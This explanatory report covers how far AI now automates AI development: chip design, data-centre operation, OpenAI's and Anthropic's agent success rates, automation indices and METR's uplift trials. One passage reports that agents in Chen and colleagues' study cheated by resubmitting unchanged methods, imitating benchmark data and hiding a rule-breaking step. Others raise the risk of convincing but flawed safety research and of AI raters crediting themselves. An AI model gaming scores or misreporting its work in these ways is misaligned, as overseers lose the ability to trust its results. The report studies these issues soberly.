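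In November 2026 the company claimed that its agents had also invented a new processor architecture, called Frostbite. It delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor core, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). The advantage falls to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that AI had not tuned for Frostbite. These figures also come from simulation, and a simple core is an easy baseline.

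A simulation can show that a processor gives the right answers. Manufacturing the chip tests many other things, including whether it reaches its intended speed, stays cool enough and works in large numbers. Google's recent TPUs have passed all of these tests. OpenAI's Jalapeño has passed only some of them. Its engineering samples run at the intended speed and power, but in August 2026 OpenAI was still checking that the chip was ready for mass production. In both cases, people designed the architecture and AI did part of the remaining work.

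### Running data centres

AI can also get more computing out of existing data centres. The scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

Google has used machine learning for cooling for much longer. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a neural network trained on sensor readings had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The network predicted how changes to pumps, fans and other equipment would affect energy use. If cooling took 10% of a site's electricity, a 40% cut would free 4% of the total. A site that has reached the limit of its power connection could use that electricity to run more chips, which can be worth more than the saving on its electricity bill.

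There is less evidence on repairs. Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs and OpenAI's success rate for monitoring training runs, both described earlier, do not show how many hours of computing would be lost without agents. An agent can restart a job or move it to another machine, but a technician still has to replace a broken chip or cable.

### How long a better design takes to matter

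Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 12 months to manufacture and install. If AI halves the design time, the cycle falls from 36 months to 24, so it runs 1.5 times faster. If AI reduced the design time to nothing, the cycle would still take 12 months and run only three times faster. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because AI has not sped up manufacturing or installation.

Jalapeño's schedule shows the same effect. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the normal time from concept to tape-out for an advanced chip. OpenAI took about 16 months, so its design stage was 1.5 to 2.25 times faster. OpenAI plans to install the first systems by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the chips to leave the factory at the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. Measured to that point, the whole project takes about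 41 months instead of 49 to 61, which is only 1.2 to 1.5 times faster.

Companies can partly make up for this delay by working on several generations of chips at once. OpenAI's second chip was well into development before the first had entered service. With three staggered teams, a company could release a chip every year even if each one took three years. But each new idea would still take just as long to reach a finished chip, so a discovery made this year won't speed up training until much later.

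Getting electricity can add a further delay. Shan and colleagues find that connecting a data centre to the power grid has repeatedly taken longer than building it or getting its hardware delivered, which is why some operators install gas turbines on site. Better chips help by doing more computation with the same power, but designing chips faster does not speed up the grid connection.

Models change much faster than chips. By August 2026, before Jalapeño had entered service, OpenAI was already describing the models that helped to design it as "earlier generations". Gains from AI-assisted chip design may arrive several models later, which limits how quickly they can compound, whereas gains from AI-written kernels can reach the next model within weeks.

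## Running experiments and proposing research ideas

AlphaEvolve and the models that write kernels work on problems whose solutions can be scored. In much of AI research, someone has to decide which question is worth the computing power, and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. OpenAI published reports on 6 September and 18 November 2026 about which parts of this work its agents do and how often they succeed.

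### The steps of one project

OpenAI sorts research work into six phases, which it took from Epoch AI. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it saw the hardest problems late in its training. The researcher decides that the idea is worth testing and designs an experiment. Someone then builds the code and the dataset, runs the training, analyses the results and communicates them to the team.

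The table shows how OpenAI's agents do in each phase. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the August to October 2026 rates for building, analysing and communicating.

| Phase | In the example | How agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Picking this idea over others | Very little of the agents' output |
| Design | Planning a fair comparison | Weak at planning experiments |
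| Build | Writing the code and preparing the problems | 43% success |
| Run | Launching and watching the training | 35% for launching, 79% for monitoring |
| Analyse | Working out whether the order mattered | 58% success |
| Communicate | Writing up the result | 69% success |

If an agent had to build, launch, monitor, analyse and write up the project alone, and each step succeeded independently at these rates, it would complete all five about 5% of the time (0.43 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58 × 0.69). This is only a rough illustration because real steps aren't independent, but agents can be useful at most stages without being able to run a whole project.

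According to OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August. OpenAI measured output by counting tokens, which weakens this as evidence that agents do little planning. A decision takes far fewer words than a program, so an agent that set a project's direction in one sentence would barely show up in the data.

Agents have more visibly changed how researchers run experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the rise.

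Agents have also become good at reproducing published research. In the CORE-Bench test, an agent gets the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

### How often agents succeed

From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly failures, the true rates are lower.

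The success rate depends heavily on the task. Besides the 79% for monitoring runs and the 25% for serving code mentioned earlier, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Building environments is probably harder to get right than monitoring runs, because a faulty environment may look fine until a model finds the loophole, while monitoring mostly involves looking for known signs of trouble.

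In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a short correction or a complete change of approach, which take very different amounts of a researcher's time.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give to agents. Suppose they give agents 50 monitoring tasks and 50 serving tasks, and the agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving tasks. The overall success rate is 52%. If the researchers learn from this and switch to 80 monitoring tasks and 20 serving tasks, the overall rate rises to 68% with no change in the model. Changes in tasks can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust a better model may give it harder work. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving every new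 model the same set of past tasks.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data undercut popular forecasts. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026. Yet in October OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

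The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher may leave out much of what they want and correct the agent later. But researchers' requests are the real work of AI development, so OpenAI's figures are a better guide to how much of that work agents can do alone.

OpenAI's September report also announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a fairly modest claim, since the tasks are well-defined and humans direct the work, and the intervention rate is compatible with it. But OpenAI's headline success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours, so they don't show how reliable the intern is on tasks that take days.

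### Who had the ideas behind Astra

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae (2026), pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Models helped implement those ideas.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and OpenAI rates it "High" for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Pre-training researchers described developing some ideas for the model in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

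The second researcher's case shows how hard it is to assign credit. If an idea fails until someone changes it, the change may matter as much as the idea, yet a list of core ideas would credit only the person who proposed it. The researchers may also remember their own contributions better than Codex's. But OpenAI sells Codex and has a reason to publish stories in which it helps. The accounts are good evidence that people still had most of the main ideas, but weak evidence of how quickly that is changing.

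OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar distinction in March 2026. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he describes experiments that once took him a week of coding and now take AI a weekend. He still would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". One of the pre-training researchers OpenAI interviewed in the autumn also claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

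### Research problems with a fixed score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had the ideas themselves. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

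share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers' method would score 64.6 and the agents' method 79.4.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a 40-hour week would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had time for many more attempts. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can score 97% partly because it suits the models and data the agents tuned it on. People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, though Anthropic says the agents designed every experiment themselves.

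*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find a training method to reduce each of ten known faults of language models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the scores and tried again.

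The score was the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, not the 40% that an ordinary average would give. An agent therefore could not score well by fixing one version of a fault and ignoring the others. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

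Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

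The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation moved each score by about 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points above the true value. Costs are easier to compare. Each agent's model use cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour. At the researchers' rate, the $18,000 that Anthropic spent on its weak-supervision experiment would buy 120 hours of human work, not much more than the two researchers probably put in.

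Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. When a test takes half an hour, an agent loses little time on a poor first idea, so the source of that idea matters less.

The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules.

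In an early follow-up, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 do the same kind of work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the unfinished model came close to the released version's scores on the ten faults. One Claude model thus directly helped train another, but the ten faults are only a small part of what Anthropic wants from a safe model.

### Two questions without a score

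Nobody can write a program that decides whether a paper answers an interesting question well, so some developers have tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

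In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built to handle. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs for each question. An author of each original paper then graded the result like a conference submission.

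The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The only fault people had to fix was a bug in the program around the model. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

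Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account by members of the same team, says the graders found the proposed directions impressive. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on weak data. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some promising results and settled on it after five hours. The other agent tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful, which the grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

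More time and money would not obviously have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not question their basic approach. They did not fake results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

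Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent program and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably aren't specific to one model or its tools. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

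These results fit Anthropic's experiment better than they first seem to. Anthropic calls its weak-supervision problem open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues class it with tasks that a program can score. Claude's agents always had a measure of how much of the gap they had closed, while the agents writing papers had to assess their own progress.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested smaller research decisions separately. Its staff looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. For each one, they showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion.

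Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance can shift each percentage by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64% comes only from moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This result makes it unlikely that the judge simply preferred suggestions from Claude.

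If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, the model's overall success rate would be

0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

where f is the share of decisions at which the researcher goes wrong. The model would win more than half the time only if f were above 68%. Researchers who make bad choices at two-thirds of their decisions would not get far, so people probably still choose better on the whole. An agent could still be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, provided the researcher can tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

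Neither percentage has a human baseline. A second researcher of equal skill would also tend to improve on a colleague's worst decisions and do worse than the best ones. Giving the same 256 moments to other researchers would show how much of the 64% comes from how Anthropic chose the moments.

### What separates execution from judgement

The agents did best when someone else had set the goal and they could measure their progress quickly. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern. Repairing a crashing cluster is hard, but the agent can see whether the cluster runs afterwards. An agent can drop a research idea in one sentence, and it may never find out that the idea was good.

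The amount of compute each test takes also matters. If it is small, an agent can try everything and needs little judgement. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 150 half-hour attempts would take 75 GPU-hours. A pre-training idea that needed 1,000 GPUs for a week would take 168,000 GPU-hours. Testing 150 such ideas would occupy all 8,192 GPUs from Microsoft's run for more than four months, so someone has to choose among them first. Small trial runs take less compute, but their results can mislead, as they did with Microsoft's data mixtures, so someone has to judge which results to trust.

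Mistakes are also harder to notice without a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on safety problems could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot. The developer would then be confident that a model was safe when it was not. OpenAI's staff already see a milder form of this problem in work that appears complete but, TechRadar reports, can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

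Anthropic doubts that judgement will hold agents back for long. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. Even if agents never learned to choose good directions, people could choose them and leave the rest to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of leading companies' work depends on open-ended research. But Anthropic also says its employees now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which makes choosing among them a larger part of the job.

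Developers may be able to train judgement directly. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, their verdicts could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correctly identified many of the faults in two papers, but both papers were poor, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything. Testing them on a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

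## Ratings of how much development work is automated

OpenAI's success rates measure how well agents do particular tasks, but not how much of a company's work they have taken over. Estimating that requires listing the work that goes into developing a model and rating AI's part in each item. Epoch AI published such a list in June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since used it to describe their own work.

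### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. For the United States, they rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Its tasks for computer researchers are too broad to track AI development. One task, "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an engineer at an AI company does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of tasks for AI development alone.

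Epoch AI divided each of the six phases described earlier into groups of tasks, with over sixty tasks in all. The "run" phase, for example, has three groups: monitoring training and test runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task further if AI might take over its parts at very different times. It also went into more detail where the work depends on judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do such work.

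Epoch AI then gave each task an automation level, based on how much it thinks current AI does.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
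| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The levels describe how people and AI divide a task, not how long it takes or how good the result is. An agent could write all the code for an experiment and still be rated only level 3 if a researcher directed it closely. A company can therefore have AI write over 80% of its code while much less of its work reaches level 4. Epoch AI calls level 4 "leads", although a person still makes the request and approves the result.

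Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and has asked AI researchers to point out missing or badly described tasks. It also doubts that a list of human tasks will stay useful. Researchers write memos to share results with colleagues, but agents may share them differently, so AI could take over research without automating memo writing. Future AI systems might also make progress by methods that don't resemble human research. The ratings could then stay low even if AI did most of the important work.

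### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own work by using Claude to rate the work described in internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index alongside figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

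Claude did less than 1% of Anthropic's AI development work at level 4 in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. That leaves more than 64% at level 3, where people still closely direct Claude. Anthropic calls the index behind these figures a prototype and plans to publish it regularly, though no second edition seems to have appeared by late November.

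The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because the index counts only whether work reaches level 4. Suppose a typical task needed five corrections from a person in February and two in August, and the rater assigns level 4 to any task that needs fewer than three. The typical task would move from level 3 to level 4, although it would still need 40% as many corrections as before. Improvement from level 2 to level 3 doesn't affect the headline figure.

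The zero at level 5 may partly reflect a strict definition. Epoch AI's level 5 requires AI to do one task with little or no human involvement. As Mint describes Anthropic's version, the AI would have to notice a problem, decide how to respond, build and test a solution, and put it into use without help. If a person told an agent to monitor a training run overnight, the agent would not qualify even if it did so perfectly.

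Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. Claude might, for example, give itself credit for work that a researcher steered. The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because it would have been 5% or more if most of that month's work was at level 3 and Claude wrongly rated a tenth of level 3 work as level 4. But this argument fails if little of February's work was at level 3, or if Anthropic used different models or instructions to rate the two months. Employees could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

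Even if the rater makes no mistakes, an index built from records probably understates the human part, because agents leave a trace of nearly everything they do and people don't. For example, if two researchers settle on a direction over lunch and one of them asks Claude to carry it out, the records will contain the request and a lot of Claude's work, but not the conversation.

### How weighting changes an index

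The 26% figure for the share of work that AI leads could be much higher or lower depending on how large tasks are weighted against small ones. Mint's article doesn't explain how Anthropic weighted them.

The table describes an invented research team with ten tasks. It shows how many hours per week the team spent on each task before it used AI, and how the head of the team divided 100 points among the tasks by importance.

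| Task | Level | Hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which ideas to pursue | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Planning experiments | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Writing experiment code | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Preparing training data | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Building practice environments | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Launching training runs | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Monitoring training runs | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Analysing results | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Writing up results | 3 | 2 | 2 |
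| Approving changes to the model | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Two of the ten tasks are at level 4, meaning AI leads them. They took 46 of the team's 100 hours and have 15 of the 100 points for importance. The team could therefore truthfully publish that AI leads 20% of the work by task count, 46% by hours, or 15% by importance.

Weighting tasks by hours is ambiguous too, because AI changes how long they take. If the team now spends only 6 hours a week supervising the code and 2 supervising the monitoring, and everything else takes as long as before, the same work takes 62 hours. The level 4 tasks take 8 of those hours, or 13%. An index weighted by current hours therefore falls as agents save more time.

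Hours worked before AI are the right weights for estimating time saved with Amdahl's law. Perfect agents on the two level 4 tasks could make the team's work at most 1.85 times faster, and the actual cut from 100 hours to 62 makes it 1.6 times faster. Weights based on importance are better for predicting whether models will improve faster, but nobody can measure importance objectively. For example, a different team head might give monitoring 20 points after a crash had ruined an expensive run.

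New work can also raise the index, just as additional code can raise AI's share of the code. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes which work a company does. If AI leads 10 of 100 equal tasks, and the company then gives agents 20 more such tasks that nobody would have done otherwise, the share rises from 10% to 25% (30/120). Keeping the list of tasks and their weights fixed would prevent this, but the index would then leave out the new work, some of which may be valuable.

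### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's September report used Epoch AI's phases but not its levels. It sorted the tokens agents produced by the kind of work they were for, and found growth in every phase between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was still by far the largest use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, while technical help and monitoring runs also grew noticeably. These token figures don't show how much of each phase people still do, so nobody can convert them into a figure like Anthropic's 26%.

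OpenAI also compares the time that agents run with the time that people work. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Time run by subagents, which are agents started by other agents, also counts. Before June, the agents' total in OpenAI's research organisation was below the human total. In mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day.

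The November update gives a figure of 5.7, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) specifies that this is per researcher per calendar day, including weekends, rather than per workday. If researchers work five days a week, that is about 8 per human workday (5.7 × 7/5). Use therefore grew about 2.6-fold from mid-August. Comparing 3.1 and 5.7 directly would give only 1.8-fold. The conversion also fits OpenAI's earlier report that the May figure was below the human total, since the update puts it at 0.5 per calendar day, or 0.7 per workday.

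| OpenAI's measure | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | Not given | About 8 (converted) |
| Median researcher's daily use | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Agent-workdays count the time agents spend running, so eight agent-workdays for each day a researcher works does not mean that agents do eight days of human work. Suppose four agents each spend two hours trying to fix the same bug, using one agent-workday in total, and one succeeds. If a person would have needed four hours for the fix and now spends one hour checking it, the agents have saved three hours, not eight. An agent that watches a training run all night might count as a workday and a half, although an engineer would have glanced at the run only a few times. The measure can also understate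 how much human work agents do, since a fast agent may finish a person's day of work in twenty minutes. If the next model did the same work twice as fast, the number of agent-workdays would halve.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over 10% ran at least 16. These peaks don't last, since 5.7 agent-workdays is only 45.6 hours of running time, equivalent to about two agents working around the clock.

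Anthropic counts agents instead of hours. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If that number held day and night, their work would add up to 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. Comparing this with OpenAI would also require the number of people those agents worked for and a common rule for when an agent counts as working.

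The dollar figures in the table use the prices OpenAI charges customers, not what the computing costs the company. A researcher's spending can rise because agents do more work, they waste more tokens, or the newest model has a higher price. At October's rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth of computing in 250 days.

Use is also very uneven. OpenAI says its heaviest users are pulling further ahead. The 90th percentile rose from about 7 times the median in September to almost 10 times in October, but it had been nearly 12 times in August. The top tenth of researchers each use $23,000 or more a day, which adds at least $2,300 to the daily average across all researchers, almost as much as the median researcher uses. Averages can therefore reflect a few heavy users more than ordinary staff.

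OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff in one question and 30% of its computing power in another. These answers are a better indication of the agents' value than how long the agents run, but the choice was hypothetical.

### What a common standard would need

CSET found that public evidence on the automation of AI development depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures, and OpenAI thinks companies should have to report their progress.

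For an index to be comparable across companies, they would all need to use the same task list and weights. The list will have to change as the work changes, so companies could report results on both the old and new versions for a few months. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a jump in the index came from better agents or from the new list.

The raters also have to be equally strict. To check this, each company could have its rater score a shared sample of work as well as the company's own. If one rater put 30% of the shared sample at level 4 and another put 20%, a similar gap between the two companies' published figures would be weak evidence of a real difference in automation. Changes to public software, such as OpenAI's Codex program, could supply part of the sample without exposing secrets, though they contain few decisions about research. Each company's own records would also have to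 be selected at random, because reports of AI's contributions lean towards successes (METR, 2026).

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that no single measure is enough, and they propose 14. They think companies could fairly easily track staff numbers, the division of computing power, and the share of spending that goes on capital rather than labour. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more effort but would be especially useful alongside an automation index. If the share of work at level 4 doubled but researchers still spent as long on that work, AI would have changed their role without saving them time.

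Outsiders need access to company records to check these ratings, and companies have reasons to keep those records private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted.

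Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, which might then be published as industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but an average can hide the company where AI leads the most work. If AI leads 10% of the work at each of four companies and 60% at a fifth, the average is 20%.

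## How much time AI saves developers and researchers

Uplift is what a person produces with AI divided by what the same person would produce without it. An uplift of 2 means the person produces twice as much with AI, and an uplift below 1 means they produce less.

Measuring exactly how much AI helps a researcher would require comparing the value of their results from the same month with and without AI, keeping their projects, colleagues and computing power the same. Since nobody can do this, experimenters randomly choose which people or tasks get AI, so that the two groups are alike on average in every other way. To measure how much AI helps AI development, a company could randomly choose which research teams get AI and wait several months for their results. No AI company is known to have done so.

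### Speed, output and value

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do, so "twice as productive" can mean several things. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of task, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

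With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. The uplift in value is between the two. If the value of a day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

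The differences between these figures grow as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive the same order from a model of a person who divides a fixed number of hours among tasks to produce the most value. The order can fail to hold if people misjudge where AI helps them.

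Counting finished tasks can exaggerate the gain even more. Suppose a researcher used to finish one task a week, worth 1. With AI, the researcher finishes that task and four others worth 0.25 each, which nobody would have done by hand. The researcher now finishes five times as many tasks, but their total value has only doubled (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2). METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. Value is the quantity that matters for AI development, but it is the hardest of these quantities to measure.

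### METR's randomised trials

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, according to the trial's abstract (quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had made the tasks take 19% longer. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut. The developers' estimate implies an uplift of 1.25 (1/0.80), while the actual uplift was 0.84 (1/1.19), so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5.

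The slowdown result is out of date because the models tested are several generations old. Its size was also uncertain at the time, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% longer. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because surveys rely on the same kind of judgement.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (an uplift of about 1.22), with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time (an uplift of about 1.04), with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect, since both ranges include zero change.

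METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

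A trial can miss most of the uplift if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.6 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 34.4 with AI, an uplift of 1.63 (56/34.4). If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the measured uplift is only 1.11 (36/32.4).

Agents also made it hard for developers to report how long each task had taken, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

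METR has considered several other designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but those tasks may not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also help with task selection, but even more people would refuse to join, and a real effect would be harder to detect. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI.

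### What staff say about themselves

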